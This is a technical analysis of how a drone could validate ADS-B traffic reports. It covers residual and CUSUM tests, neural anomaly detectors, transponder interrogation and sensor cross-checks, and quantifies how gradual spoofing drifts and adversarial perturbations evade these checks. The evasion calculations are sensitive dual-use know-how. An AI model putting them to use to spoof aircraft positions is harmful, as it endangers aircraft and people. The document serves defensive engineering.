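An attacker can avoid jumps by gradually moving the false position away from the true one. The Kalman filter then follows the false reports, because it is designed to track aircraft that may change speed and direction.

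Suppose the tracker receives one report per second, adds half of each residual to its position estimate and adds a sixth of it to its velocity estimate. The reported position starts to drift sideways at 5 metres per second. Without random errors, the residuals would be:

| Seconds since the drift began | Error in the reported position | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 m | 5.0 m |
| 2 | 10 m | 6.7 m |
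| 4 | 20 m | 5.2 m |
| 8 | 40 m | 0.5 m |
| 60 | 300 m | 0 m |

The residual never exceeds 7 metres, well below the threshold of 112 metres. After eight seconds, the filter's velocity estimate includes the drift, so it predicts the false positions almost exactly. If the attacker also changes the reported velocity to match, and the filter uses it, even the small residuals at the start mostly disappear. After a minute, the helicopter is 300 metres from its reported position, an error the drone must detect within five seconds under the example requirement.

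An accelerating drift moves the false position away faster and is hardly easier to detect. If the drift accelerates at 1 metre per second each second, the filter has to raise its velocity estimate at the same rate. It adds a sixth of the residual to that estimate each second, so the residual settles at 6 metres. The false position is 300 metres off after about 25 seconds.

Cumulative tests can catch errors that are too small to fail any single check but that persist. A common one is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) compares with the chi-square test. It subtracts an allowance b from the size of each residual and adds the remainder to a running total, which cannot fall below zero:

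Cₖ = max(0, Cₖ₋₁ + |rₖ| − b).

The software raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. Suppose one axis has a random error of 30 metres, an allowance of 35 metres and a limit of 150. Genuine residuals average 24 metres in size, so the total mostly stays near zero. If someone shifts the reported positions but leaves the reported velocity unchanged, a filter that relies heavily on the velocity will keep predicting positions that fall short. If they fall short by 40 metres on average, the total grows by about 7.5 metres per report and passes the limit after some 20 reports. Few of those residuals would have failed a 112-metre test. However, at one report per second, detection takes about 20 seconds, which is longer than the 17 seconds the drone could spare for checking.

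CUSUM does not detect the steady drift in the table, because the residuals fade and leave nothing to add up. An attacker can also calculate how to avoid detection. *Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2020) describes an attacker who raises the total to its limit and then keeps it there without setting off an alarm. In the example, ignoring random errors, keeping the total at its limit means holding every residual at 35 metres. With this filter, that corresponds to an acceleration of 5.8 metres per second squared, enough to move the false position 300 metres in about 10 seconds.

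Lowering the allowance would also make the test stricter on real pilots. In an ordinary turn of 3 degrees per second at 180 knots, the helicopter accelerates sideways at 4.9 metres per second squared and leaves a residual of 29 metres, so the attacker's residual of 35 metres would look like a slightly steeper turn.

Other tests check for patterns in the residuals. For a genuine aircraft in steady flight, the residuals should scatter evenly on both sides of zero, so a long run on one side is suspicious. *Detection of Hidden Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) adds checks on the sign and size of successive residuals to the chi-square test. To evade such checks, an attacker has to mix in small residuals of the opposite sign instead of always pushing in one direction, which slows the attack but does not stop it.

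These methods come from general research on control systems, where the detector often has a record of the commands given to the system. A computer that runs a chemical plant, for example, can use the commands it sent to the valves to predict what the sensors should show. The drone has no record of the helicopter pilot's control inputs, so its filter has to allow for any reasonable manoeuvre and will also accept a false position that moves within the same limits.

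### Detectors trained on normal flights

Airliners tend to climb, turn and descend in similar places and at similar speeds, and a neural network can learn these patterns from recorded flights. To check incoming reports, the network either predicts the next one or reconstructs a series it has just received. A large error suggests that the reports are unlike the flights in its training data.

Habler and Shabtai (2017) started this line of work with *Using LSTM Encoder-Decoder Algorithm for Detecting Anomalous ADS-B Messages*. They used a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which processes a sequence step by step and retains information from earlier steps. The network's encoder compresses 15 messages into a short list of numbers, and its decoder rebuilds the messages from that list. Because the network trains only on genuine flights, it should rebuild normal sequences well and abnormal ones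 badly. They set the alarm threshold so that 95% of genuine sequences would pass.

In one study, researchers trained a separate model for each of six airline routes, with 54 to 80 flights per route, and inserted false data into flights the models had not seen. The models flagged random noise and segments copied from a different route at the first false message. They took much longer to detect a gradual change in altitude. Each false message moved the reported altitude another 400 feet from the true one, and the first alarm came after 26 to 37 messages on average, when the reported altitude was more than 10,000 feet wrong.

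The false alarm rate averaged 4.3%. Requiring 15 suspicious sequences in a row before raising an alarm cut it to between 0.05% and 1.3%, depending on the route. The model still detected every attack, but later.

A model tied to one route is of little use to a drone that shares low airspace with helicopters, which may fly from a hospital to a different accident site each time. *VizADS-B* (Akerman, Habler and Shabtai, 2019) modelled an area instead of a route. It turned the traffic around each of five airports into a series of images and trained a network to reproduce them, so that the network could also learn how aircraft move relative to one another. The network detected ghost aircraft, floods of false aircraft and altered altitudes at most of the airports, but it often missed aircraft whose heading had been reversed, since this changes only a small part of the image. It also relied on a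 person to review up to 10 suspicious images an hour, with each false alarm taking about five seconds to dismiss, and a drone that steers itself has nobody to do this.

In *New Machine Learning Approaches for Intrusion Detection in ADS-B*, Ngamboé, Marrocco and colleagues (2025) compared two newer designs for use by air traffic control on the ground, a transformer and an extended LSTM (xLSTM). The transformer compares every report in a sequence with every other, and the xLSTM has a larger memory than the original LSTM. The researchers first trained both to predict the next report in genuine traffic, then trained them on labelled examples of three attacks, which added 82 feet of altitude, 1.9 knots of speed or 1 degree of heading with each report.

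| | xLSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score on the three trained attacks | 98.9% | 94.3% |
| False alarms | 1.2% | 5.6% |
| Missed attacks | 1.0% | 5.6% |
| F1 score on an attack not used in training | 91.0% | 83.2% |
| Computing time on the trained attacks | 7.26 s | 2.1 s |

The F1 score combines the share of attacks the detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. In the attack that was new to the detectors, the aircraft's reported speed dropped to zero and its reported position stopped changing.

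These are good scores, and on speed drift both designs beat the 88.6% to 94% reached by earlier detectors. But the delay includes the time needed to collect reports as well as the computing time. The data had one report every 10 seconds and the detectors used 50 reports at a time, so each sequence covered about eight minutes. The encounter between the drone and the helicopter lasts one minute. A detector built for one-second reports could fill its sequence in 50 seconds, but it would need retraining and retesting on that data.

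The simulated attacks were also easier to detect than a careful attacker's would be, because each changed only one field. When the reported speed grows by 1.9 knots per report and the positions do not change to match, the reported speed differs from the speed implied by the positions by 25 knots after 13 reports. That is three times the error calculated earlier for a 10-second comparison of velocity and position, so a simple rule might catch this attack well before the 50th report. The scores do not measure how well the networks would detect a drift in which position, speed and heading all agree.

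### Attacks on the detectors

Learned detectors are also vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to the input chosen to exploit how the network calculates its output. These changes can make the detector give a wrong answer, a weakness that simple rules mostly avoid. The same technique can mislead a learned controller, but that is a separate problem.

In *Adversarial Attacks against Deep-Learning-Based Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Models*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested four prediction- or reconstruction-based detectors on 40 flights. Half the test data was genuine and half contained simulated anomalies. The detectors classified 90% to 94% of the data correctly before the attack, but only 51% to 53% under the strongest attack, which is about as accurate as random guessing.

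Nearly all of the loss came from false alarms. The detectors flagged 5% to 9% of genuine data before the attack and 91% to 94% after it. The share of anomalies they missed fell from 8–11% to 2–4%, because the perturbation made nearly all the data look abnormal, whether or not it was genuine. So the experiment does not show that an attacker could use perturbations to hide a false track, and Luo and colleagues did not report a test of that.

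If the drone deletes flagged tracks, an attacker could make it discard a real helicopter's track by slightly altering the helicopter's reports. The attacker would have to replace the helicopter's own messages on the air, which is harder than inventing a fake aircraft, but may not need full knowledge of the detector. Perturbations that Luo and colleagues designed for one network also reduced the accuracy of the other three by 29% to 37%.

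Training the detectors on examples of the attack raised accuracy to 75–78%, still well below the original level. An attacker could also switch to a perturbation that the training did not include.

### Why a high score can still mean mostly false alarms

Researchers usually test detectors on data in which attacks are common. In the final test by Ngamboé and colleagues, three quarters of the examples were attacks, split equally among three types. In service, nearly all tracks are genuine, so the same detector gives very different results.

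Suppose a detector as good as the xLSTM examines 100,000 tracks, of which 100 are false. It misses 1% of the false tracks, so it catches 99. It also raises false alarms on 1.2% of the 99,900 genuine tracks, or about 1,199. Only 7.6% of its 1,298 alarms are correct. Its F1 score falls from 98.9% to 14%, even though its error rates are unchanged.

In general, if a share q of tracks is false, the detector catches a share d of them and it flags a share f of genuine tracks, then the share of correct alarms is

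qd / (qd + (1 − q)f).

When q is small, the share of alarms that are correct depends far more on f than on d. Catching every false track instead of 99% of them would raise that share only from 7.6% to 7.7%, while cutting the false alarm rate from 1.2% to 0.12% would raise it to 45%.

A realistic value for q depends on the place and time. An industry workgroup estimated that 41,000 flights encountered spoofing in one month of 2024, or about 1,300 a day. Habler and Shabtai cite a 2015 IATA estimate of roughly 100,000 flights a day worldwide. That makes q about 1.3%, so about half of the detector's alarms would be correct. Since q varies so much by region, a warning based on a method like that of Park and colleagues could make a drone's own detector more useful by letting the software lower its threshold only where false positions are likely.

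The calculation assumes one decision per track, but many detectors make a new decision with every message. Ying, Mazer and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting ADS-B Spoofing Attacks using Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network to tell real transmitters from false ones by the shape of the radio signal at a single receiver. It caught 99.34% of false messages and flagged 0.43% of genuine ones. But an aircraft sends about two messages a second, or 7,200 an hour, so 0.43% amounts to 31 false alarms an hour for each aircraft. Ten tracks would produce 310 an hour, far above the drone's target of one in 1,000 hours.

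Combining many messages might not help much, because if an aircraft's transmitter has an unusual signal, all of its messages will probably look suspicious. The test may also have been too easy, because Ying and colleagues recorded the genuine messages outdoors and the false ones in a chamber lined to absorb echoes. The network may partly have learned to distinguish the two places.

### False tracks that move like real aircraft

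All of these checks compare a report with the way genuine aircraft behave. An attacker can pass them by sending a smooth track with sensible speeds, matching velocities and well-formed messages. For instance, a recording of a real helicopter flight can pass when somebody retransmits it on another day, because the motion in it is natural.

If false reports have the same statistical distribution as genuine ones, any test that uses only the reports will flag both at the same rate, whatever network or threshold it uses. The drone's target allows one false rejection in 1,000 flight hours across 10 tracks, or one in 10,000 hours per track. It would therefore reject a perfectly imitated ghost aircraft only about once in 10,000 hours. To do better, the drone has to measure something that the sender did not write into the message.

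## Checking a broadcast position by interrogating the aircraft

A drone can check a broadcast position by querying the other aircraft's transponder and timing the reply, which gives a distance that does not depend on the broadcast position. This method, called active interrogation, is the only independent check built into standard collision avoidance equipment.

### Distance from the delay of a reply

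The drone transmits a query on 1030 MHz containing the helicopter's 24-bit address. The helicopter's Mode S transponder decodes the query, waits, and replies on 1090 MHz. All such transponders aim for the same turnaround time, 128 microseconds, so the drone subtracts that from the total delay T. The remaining time covers the trip out and back. Halving it and multiplying by the speed of light c gives the distance:

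r = c(T − 128 µs) / 2.

At three nautical miles, or 5,556 metres, the signal takes 18.5 microseconds each way. The reply arrives 165 microseconds after the query, and more than three quarters of that time is turnaround inside the helicopter, so small errors in the turnaround matter. *Comparison of Active TCAS Slant Range Measurements with Interpolated Passive Position Reports* (Thompson, 2000), a study by MIT's Lincoln Laboratory for the FAA, gives the standard's tolerance as 0.25 microseconds either way. Light travels 75 metres in that time, or about 37 metres each way, so a transponder that meets the standard can make an aircraft seem that much too near or too far. This bias stays almost constant for a given transponder. Jitter of up to 0.08 microseconds shifts individual measurements by up to a further 12 metres.

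The drone must also calculate the distance that the broadcast implies. It first adjusts both aircraft's GNSS positions to the moment of the measurement, because at a closing speed of 180 knots the distance shrinks by 93 metres every second. It then includes the altitudes, because the radio measures slant range, the straight-line distance between the aircraft, rather than distance over the ground. The residual is the measured slant range minus the calculated one.

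An invented track, however smooth, fails this check unless a transponder replies from the distance implied by the broadcast position. A real helicopter with a spoofed GNSS receiver does reply, so the check can reveal its false position only if the measured distance differs greatly from the implied one.

### Querying distant aircraft less often

Every query and reply takes up time on frequencies that air traffic control also needs. TCAS accounted for about half of all transmissions on 1090 MHz, according to *Improved Hybrid Surveillance* (2012), a specification that Honeywell wrote for the European research programme SESAR.

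Hybrid surveillance reduces this load by using broadcasts to track aircraft that are still far away. *TCAS II use of ADS-B surveillance data through hybrid surveillance* (1999) describes how TCAS queries a newly detected aircraft and compares the measured position with the broadcast one. If they agree, TCAS tracks the aircraft passively, from broadcasts alone, until it comes near. TCAS then resumes regular queries, so that any advisory depends on measured distances and not on the other aircraft's navigation.

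The Civil Aviation Authority of Fiji's *Aeronautical Telecommunications Volume IV* sets out the current ICAO rules, which it adopts as national standards. During passive tracking, the system must repeat the check every 10 to 60 seconds. It must query once a second if the intruder is within three miles, or would come within three miles in the next 60 seconds at its present closing speed, provided the vertical separation is also small or shrinking fast. For a helicopter closing at 180 knots, these queries therefore start at six miles. If a check fails, the system must stop relying on the broadcasts and track the intruder by interrogation.

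Honeywell's specification calculates how long the next check can wait. It assumes that the intruder begins to accelerate towards the ownship at 11 feet per second squared, about a third of gravity, and finds the time t at which once-a-second queries would become necessary:

r₀ + v₀t + ½at² + 60(v₀ + at) = 3 nautical miles.

Here r₀ is the current distance, v₀ is its rate of change (negative when the aircraft are closing) and a is −11 feet per second squared. The software rounds t down and keeps it between 10 and 60 seconds. For a helicopter 10 miles away and closing at 180 knots, the next check is due in 22 seconds. At constant speed the helicopter would take 80 seconds to reach the six-mile point, so the rule leaves a wide margin for a pilot who speeds up. But r₀ and v₀ come from the broadcasts being checked, so a false report that makes a nearby aircraft seem distant also postpones the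 next check.

A newer mode, extended hybrid surveillance, does not query an aircraft if its broadcasts carry good quality values, including a NIC of at least 6 and a NACp of at least 7, and the received signal is weak enough to suggest that the aircraft is far away. Since an attacker can forge the quality values, most of the protection comes from the signal strength, which the attacker can also influence by choosing the transmitting power.

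The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Report on Improved Hybrid Surveillance Validation* (2015) describes tests of this mode on an Airbus aircraft around Toulouse. The main concern was that a nearby aircraft's signal might be too weak to trigger a check. This happened in 12 of 141,871 samples, each time briefly. The mode avoided about 70% of queries, and later flights raised the estimate to 83%. However, no aircraft broadcast a wrong position during the trials, so they tested the switch to active queries only on aircraft broadcasting correct positions.

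Honeywell's specification includes simulations of TCAS starting active tracking too late. Limiting active tracking to a range of six miles removed about 2% of resolution advisories. At shorter ranges, TCAS had to strengthen its first advisory noticeably more often, because too little time remained for a gentle manoeuvre.

False ADS-B data can also make TCAS issue false resolution advisories while it switches from passive to active tracking. A proposal to amend the ICAO standard describes cases in which jumps in the intruder's ADS-B position affected the threat calculation, even though TCAS was about to replace those positions with measurements. The current rules require systems to guard against such leftover data.

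### How closely the two distances must agree

The tolerance has to be wide enough to allow for errors in genuine broadcasts. ICAO's limit in 1999 was 200 metres, but nobody had flight data to support it. Thompson tested the limit with recordings from June 1999, mostly from the Los Angeles Basin. Two FAA aircraft had interrogated each other and two other aircraft, which gave 20 usable encounters.

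In 13 of these encounters, the target aircraft extrapolated its position between GPS fixes before broadcasting it, as the standards require. The measured distance was always within 200 metres of the calculated one, and on average it was 64 metres longer, with a standard deviation of about 42 metres. The turnaround tolerance explains at most 37 metres of this average difference. Thompson suggests that antenna cables and the calibration of the TCAS units could account for the rest. The differences did not grow with distance. The sample was small, though, with four transponders from a single manufacturer.

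The target in the other seven encounters was a business jet with experimental equipment that broadcast its last GPS fix without extrapolating. When the jet approached another aircraft head-on, its outdated position was further away than the jet itself, so the measured distance was on average 50 to 88 metres shorter than the distance to the broadcast position. After the two aircraft had passed each other, the outdated position was nearer, and the measured distance was 178 to 218 metres longer. Thompson calculated that the positions were about 0.9 seconds old.

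Thompson's conclusion that no difference exceeded the 200-metre limit holds only for the 13 encounters with extrapolated positions. Some of the jet's averages were over the limit, so a drone using it would have rejected a genuine aircraft because of a delay of less than a second.

Later limits are looser. Honeywell's specification takes its values from a draft of the US standard DO-300A, which allowed a difference of 290 metres at the first check and 340 metres at later ones. The draft assumed a position accuracy of 93 metres, which US rules require of ADS-B equipment. The altitude also had to agree within 100 feet, and the bearing, or direction, within 45 degrees if the system could measure it. The ICAO rules give no numbers and refer to the finished version of DO-300A. The 340-metre limit seems to have been kept, because a flight test in 2025 used 1,115 feet, the same distance.

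### Test flights with an omnidirectional antenna

Airliners measure bearing with a directional antenna, but many drones have no room for one. Under an FAA contract, Sagetech Avionics tested whether a simpler antenna that receives equally from all sides could be used instead. The company's *Airborne Omni-Directional Surveillance* reports the results.

The company installed a prototype of ACAS Xr on an uncrewed TigerShark aircraft, with one omnidirectional antenna underneath. In March, May and August 2025, the TigerShark flew 136 encounters with a Cessna 172 in New York State. It flew eight more over a transponder on the ground that stood in for an intruder. In March the prototype received the Cessna's true ADS-B data. In May and August the testers shifted the reported latitude, longitude or altitude in some encounters to imitate errors and spoofing. A light aircraft also carried the prototype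 near Portland, Seattle and Los Angeles to test it in heavy radio traffic.

The prototype was meant to accept a broadcast position if the measured and calculated distances differed by less than 1,115 feet and the altitudes by less than 100 feet. In one encounter, it accepted a position that was off by 500 feet and rejected it when the testers increased the error to 1,750 feet. Most results followed this pattern. The antenna also picked up replies reliably, and Sagetech Avionics concluded that it could support systems like ACAS Xr.

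Some true positions failed the check, however, and several false positions passed although the offset should have made them fail. Sagetech Avionics had not found the cause of either problem, and its final report gives no rate for them. The flights show that the check can work on a drone, but an engineer could not use them to claim that it rejects 99% of false positions.

One likely contributor is that the prototype had two validators, one in the surveillance receiver and one in the ACAS Xr software, and accepted a position if either of them did. The receiver's validator often rejected a position that the system still treated as valid. Suppose each validator wrongly accepts 1% of false positions and wrongly rejects 1% of true ones, and that their errors are independent. Accepting a position if either validator passes it cuts wrong rejections to 0.01% but raises wrong acceptances to almost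 2%. Requiring both to pass would swap those figures. The "either" rule makes sense if the main concern is losing real traffic, but it protects less well against spoofing.

In multiple cases, ADS-B correctly failed the check but the tracker still selected it as the source for the track, so the avoidance logic kept using the rejected position. Sagetech Avionics accepts that this may be reasonable when there is no other source. It suggests that the system should probably switch to active tracking where available, and recommends reviewing the requirements to make sure this happens.

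The flights revealed other faults:

- The prototype switched rapidly back and forth between tracking modes.
- ADS-B tracks often dropped out unexpectedly, partly perhaps because of where the antennas were.
- The prototype queried some aircraft far beyond the range it needed, because problems in its receiver kept it from using their broadcasts.
- Some warnings blinked on and off, turn advisories often reversed near the closest approach, and some alerts concerned aircraft that were well clear.
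- One stretch of the Los Angeles flight, about 2,800 seconds long, yielded only 322 seconds of relevant tracking of aircraft with older Mode C transponders. The standard asks for at least 5,000, so the false-track rate for such aircraft remains uncertain.

The faulty advisories make spoofing tests harder to interpret because testers must work out whether false data or the software's own faults caused a bad manoeuvre. All the flights used version 4 of the ACAS Xr software, and version 5 corrects some of the faults. The ACAS Xr standard was still unfinished in spring 2026, when EUROCAE (2026), the European avionics standards body, invited comments on a draft until 4 May. A US bill would require the FAA to work with a standards organisation to finish and publish the standard, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *ALERT Act Section by Section*.

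Sagetech Avionics also suggests querying nearby aircraft less often than once a second to reduce interference. That would give the drone fewer measurements when it most needs them. In the 17 seconds it could spend checking, querying every second gives about 17 measurements, while querying every five seconds gives three or four.

### Which false positions pass a distance check

A measured distance only places the helicopter somewhere on a circle around the drone, and a tolerance of 340 metres widens that circle into a ring. If the helicopter is three nautical miles away, the check accepts any reported position between 5,216 and 5,896 metres from the drone, in any direction. The helicopter could be straight ahead while its broadcast places it straight behind. The acceptance region, which is the set of false positions that pass the check, covers 23.7 square kilometres. A circle with a radius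 of 300 metres, the largest error that the example requirement allows, covers 0.28 square kilometres.

The check is especially weak against sideways errors. Suppose the true distance is r and the reported position is a distance d to one side, at right angles to the line between the aircraft. The reported position is then √(r² + d²) from the drone. It passes if that exceeds r by no more than the tolerance τ, so the largest sideways error that passes is

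d = √((r + τ)² − r²) = √(2rτ + τ²).

With r = 5,556 metres and τ = 340 metres, d is about 1.97 kilometres.

| True distance | Time left at 180 knots | Largest sideways error that passes | Error in direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 nautical miles | 120 s | 2.77 km | 14° |
| 3 nautical miles | 60 s | 1.97 km | 20° |
| 1 nautical mile | 20 s | 1.17 km | 32° |

If the helicopter's GNSS position is wrong by a fixed amount, the check will often catch the error as the aircraft get closer, but it may do so too late. A sideways error of 1.17 kilometres is not caught until the helicopter is one mile away. That leaves 20 seconds before the aircraft meet, less than the 33 seconds the drone has reserved for its manoeuvre.

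Cutting the tolerance from 340 to 40 metres would still let through a sideways error of 670 metres at three miles. It would also reject many aircraft broadcasting their true positions, because the average difference in the 1999 flights was 64 metres. A sideways error of 300 metres changes the distance by only 8 metres, much less than the possible turnaround bias. An error of 300 metres directly towards or away from the drone changes the distance by the full 300, still within the current tolerance. So the standard check cannot meet the example requirement by itself.

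This geometry may explain some of the false positions that passed in Sagetech Avionics' flights. If an offset of 1,750 feet is purely sideways, it changes the distance at three miles by 84 feet. The change would not exceed the 1,115-foot tolerance until the aircraft were about 800 feet apart. Sagetech Avionics recommends finding out whether a bearing measurement would have stopped the false positions from passing.

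Repeating the measurement does not always remove the ambiguity. Suppose the drone flies straight while the helicopter is 30 degrees to the right of its path, and the broadcast gives the mirror-image position 30 degrees to the left. If the reported track stays a mirror image of the true one, both positions remain equally far from the drone. The drone can make the distances differ by moving sideways. After 340 metres, they differ by about 340 metres, which is enough for the false position to fail the check. At 60 knots this takes about 11 seconds, not counting the turn. If the drone goes right, it flies towards the real helicopter.

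Software could detect the mismatch sooner by tracking changes in the residual as well as its size. The turnaround bias is nearly constant, so it mostly cancels when one measurement is subtracted from another. An unexpected change of 100 metres over a few seconds would be suspicious, even though a residual of 100 metres is normal. But a real aircraft's reported position can also shift between measurements, for example when the delay in its broadcasts varies, so the engineer would have to set this threshold from flight data too.

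### What a directional antenna adds

A directional antenna estimates the bearing of a reply by comparing the strength and phase of the signal at different parts of the antenna. According to Katz and colleagues, this is difficult and the errors are correlated over time, so averaging several replies may not remove them. The 45-degree tolerance allows for these errors.

The bearing check still removes three quarters of the ring. It rejects a helicopter that is ahead but reports a position behind, and it rejects the mirror-image position in the last example, 60 degrees from the true one. The remaining arc reaches 45 degrees to either side of the true direction. At three miles, a position at the right distance but 45 degrees off is 4.25 kilometres from the helicopter. The sideways error of 1.97 kilometres is only 20 degrees off in bearing, so it also passes the check. A directional antenna catches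 large errors in direction, but it cannot confirm a position to within a few hundred metres.

The system skips the bearing check if it has an omnidirectional antenna. Sagetech Avionics notes that the drone can instead calculate the intruder's bearing from ADS-B data. The avoidance logic can use that bearing to choose which way to turn, but it does not test the broadcast, because a false position gives a false bearing. If the drone rejects the ADS-B data, it loses this bearing too and has only the helicopter's distance and reported altitude. It may still be able to choose between climbing and descending, but it has no basis for choosing a left or right turn.

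### What a reply cannot prove

Active interrogation relies on the intruder to report its altitude in the reply and does not measure it independently. Comparing the replied altitude with the broadcast altitude can help detect false reports sent under a real helicopter's address, because the helicopter's transponder replies with its own altitude. The comparison does not detect a faulty altimeter that supplies both values, or a transmitter that sends the same false altitude in its broadcasts and replies.

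The measured distance hardly helps to check the reported altitude, for the same geometric reason as with sideways errors. If both aircraft are at the same height and three miles apart, reporting an altitude 1,000 feet too high changes the calculated slant range by about 8 metres. Yet that error could make the drone descend when it should climb. Vertical avoidance therefore still depends on an unverified altitude.

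A missing reply is also ambiguous. A ghost aircraft does not answer, but a real transponder may be busy with another query, or the body of the aircraft may block the signal. Honeywell's specification therefore requires the system to retry in the following cycles before it gives up on an intruder. Each attempt uses some of the drone's 17 seconds, so the engineer must decide how many unanswered queries are enough to call a track false.

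The distance calculation assumes that an ordinary transponder sent the reply after about 128 microseconds. The drone measures only the total delay, so it cannot separate travel time from turnaround time. An attacker whose transmitter answers queries can therefore pass as a real aircraft, and one who controls the timing can also influence the measured distance, as Longo and colleagues showed in the laboratory. Active interrogation is much more useful against attackers who only broadcast, and against genuine aircraft with wrong GNSS positions. To detect a false aircraft that answers, the drone needs a measurement that does not rely on a reply, such as a radar echo.

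## Checking against radar, cameras and other sensors

Radar, cameras and microphones detect an aircraft by its echo, appearance or noise, so they work even if the aircraft transmits nothing. Engineers call them non-cooperative sensors. If the drone's radar shows a helicopter at the position given in the broadcast, faking that match would take much more than a radio transmitter. But the software first has to work out whether the radar detection and the broadcast refer to the same aircraft.

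### Matching a broadcast to a sensor track

Different clocks usually timestamp the broadcast track and the sensor track. If one clock is three seconds off, a helicopter flying at 180 knots appears 278 metres from its true position. In August 2025, Reliable Robotics, a company that has flown a Cessna Caravan with nobody on board, tested a system that sent ground-radar tracks to the aircraft. The company synchronised the air and ground clocks before each flight. It considers this step "likely untenable" for a system that has to meet the standards, and warns that a loss of GPS could disrupt the timing. GNSS interference could therefore corrupt a broadcast position and disturb the clocks needed to check it.

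The tracks also use different coordinates. A broadcast gives latitude, longitude and altitude, while a sensor on the drone measures direction and perhaps distance from the drone. *Demonstrating ViSafe* (Kapoor, Higgins and colleagues, 2025) describes the conversion for a camera-only avoidance system. A neural network finds the intruder in the image and estimates its distance. The software uses the camera's calibration to turn the pixel position and distance into a point in space, then uses the drone's heading to express that point as distances north, east and down.

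An outdated heading makes all the surrounding traffic appear rotated around the drone. If the drone is turning at 3 degrees per second and its heading is one second old, an aircraft three nautical miles away appears about 290 metres to one side of its true position. Reliable Robotics noticed that traffic on the remote pilot's map rotated slightly around the Caravan whenever the Caravan turned.

Software can also convert the broadcast into the sensor's coordinates. *TartanAviation* (2024) labeled aircraft in video by interpolating ADS-B positions to match the camera's 24 frames per second and projecting them into the image. Comparing positions in the image uses only direction, so the camera's rough distance estimate does not affect the result.

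Once the clocks and coordinates agree, the tracker extrapolates both tracks to the same instant and subtracts one position from the other. It scales the difference by the combined uncertainty and compares the result with a threshold, as in the chi-square test on a single track. Here, if the errors in the two position estimates are independent, the covariance S is the sum of their covariances, P₁ + P₂.

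The ground radar that Reliable Robotics used typically differed from ADS-B by 120 feet (37 metres) in distance and 0.72 degrees in direction. These figures include the errors of both sources. At three nautical miles from the radar, 0.72 degrees is 70 metres sideways. If the errors follow a bell curve, a threshold that passes 99.9% of genuine pairs of radar and ADS-B readings allows a difference of 136 metres in distance or 259 metres sideways. At the same range, active interrogation could miss a sideways error of 1.97 kilometres.

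A single radar check would still not meet the example requirement. A position 300 metres to one side would pass about one check in four because of random errors. Using the threshold of 34.8, calculated earlier to keep false rejections to one in 1,000 hours, would widen the sideways limit to 412 metres.

With several aircraft, the software discards every pair of broadcast and sensor track that exceeds the threshold, then usually picks the combination of remaining pairs with the smallest total distance. Each sensor track should confirm only one broadcast. Otherwise, an attacker could place a ghost beside a real helicopter, and the helicopter's echo would confirm both. Even with this rule, the software may match the echo to the ghost and leave the helicopter's true broadcast unconfirmed.

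*Ontology-Based Anomaly Detection for Air Traffic Control Systems* (2022) proposes flagging any ADS-B track within radar range that matches neither a primary nor a secondary radar track. A false aircraft that answers radar queries could match on secondary radar, so a check against spoofing should require a primary echo. However, an unmatched broadcast and an unmatched echo a mile apart may well come from one real aircraft with a wrong GNSS position.

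### Range, field of view, altitude and delay

Published figures come mostly from short flight campaigns. Sagetech Avionics' *Hybrid Onboard and Ground-Based Sensor Integration of ACAS Xr DAA* covers three radars tested in North Dakota. Klang's *Evaluation of Avoidance Maneuvers Using SARA PANCAS DAA System* (2022) reports on microphones fitted to a 15-pound drone. *Designing a Surveillance Sensor Network with Information Clearinghouse for Advanced Air Mobility* (2023) lists the ranges of several ground sensors.

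| Sensor | Range | Field of view | Altitude | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground radar in California (Skyler) | Tracks out to 16 nautical miles | Area around a fixed site | Error of about 41 m at three miles | 0.4 s on the data link alone |
| Ground radars in North Dakota (DeTect and Vantis) | Not reported | Area around a fixed site | None | Over 3 s for DeTect; 0.5 to 0.7 s for Vantis |
| Airborne radar (EchoFlight) | Mostly within 1 nautical mile | Ahead | Readings spread over about 2,000 ft | Not reported |
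| Cameras | 0.4 km for one ground camera | All round, with enough cameras | Calculated from angle and estimated distance | 8 updates a second in ViSafe |
| Microphones | 0.5 km for one ground sensor | All round | Not reported | 5.4 s for sound to travel one nautical mile |

The ranges depend heavily on the target. The 0.5-kilometre acoustic sensor is designed to find small drones, which are much quieter than helicopters. Radar positions also become less accurate with distance, because a fixed error in angle produces a larger error in position. According to Reliable Robotics, a position error of 500 feet at five miles grows to about 1,000 feet at ten. The company recommends using radar tracks only where the radar's performance has been established.

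Radar measures the speed of an approaching aircraft directly, so one measurement can check both the broadcast position and the broadcast velocity. *RADAR Perception for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance onboard small-scale Quadrotor UAVs* (2026) reports that radar has a longer detection range than cameras or lidar, but poor resolution and a lot of noise in cluttered surroundings. Drones encounter a lot of clutter when they fly near the ground.

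Cameras measure direction better than distance. Kapoor and colleagues ran separate Kalman filters for angle and range, because noisy range estimates degraded the angles in a combined filter. Cameras therefore complement active interrogation, which measures distance well and direction badly. At three miles, a sideways error of 300 metres is about 3 degrees, but detecting the helicopter that far away is difficult. ViSafe avoided intruders in real flights at closing speeds of up to 144 km/h, less than half the 180 knots (333 km/h) in the helicopter example.

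Microphones don't need to be aimed, but the sound they pick up comes from where the aircraft was when it made the sound. A helicopter crossing at 90 knots moves about 250 metres while its sound travels one nautical mile, so the software must compare the sound's direction with an earlier broadcast position. A single acoustic sensor cannot locate an aircraft precisely, according to *A Survey on Detection, Classification, and Tracking of UAVs* (2024). People in the industry told GAO that acoustic sensors work best in quiet, remote places.

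In Klang's final test, the microphones detected a Cessna 206 on all 16 approaches. That result is encouraging, but it is also consistent with a true detection rate as low as 83%, and Klang's company makes the system. The test began with many false alarms, which the team traced to a failed engine-speed sensor on the drone.

### Radar tracks for ACAS Xr in North Dakota

Between April and July 2025, Sagetech Avionics fed radar tracks into its prototype of ACAS Xr during 270 encounters in North Dakota. The first 64 encounters, and another 82 in June, tested a DeTect ground radar with two drones (a ScanEagle and a Skyfish M6) and a Piper light aircraft as the intruder. The last 124 tested the Vantis ground network and an EchoFlight radar carried on a Cessna that stood in for a drone. The testers switched the sources on and off in different combinations to compare radar with ADS-B and see how ACAS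 Xr performed on radar alone.

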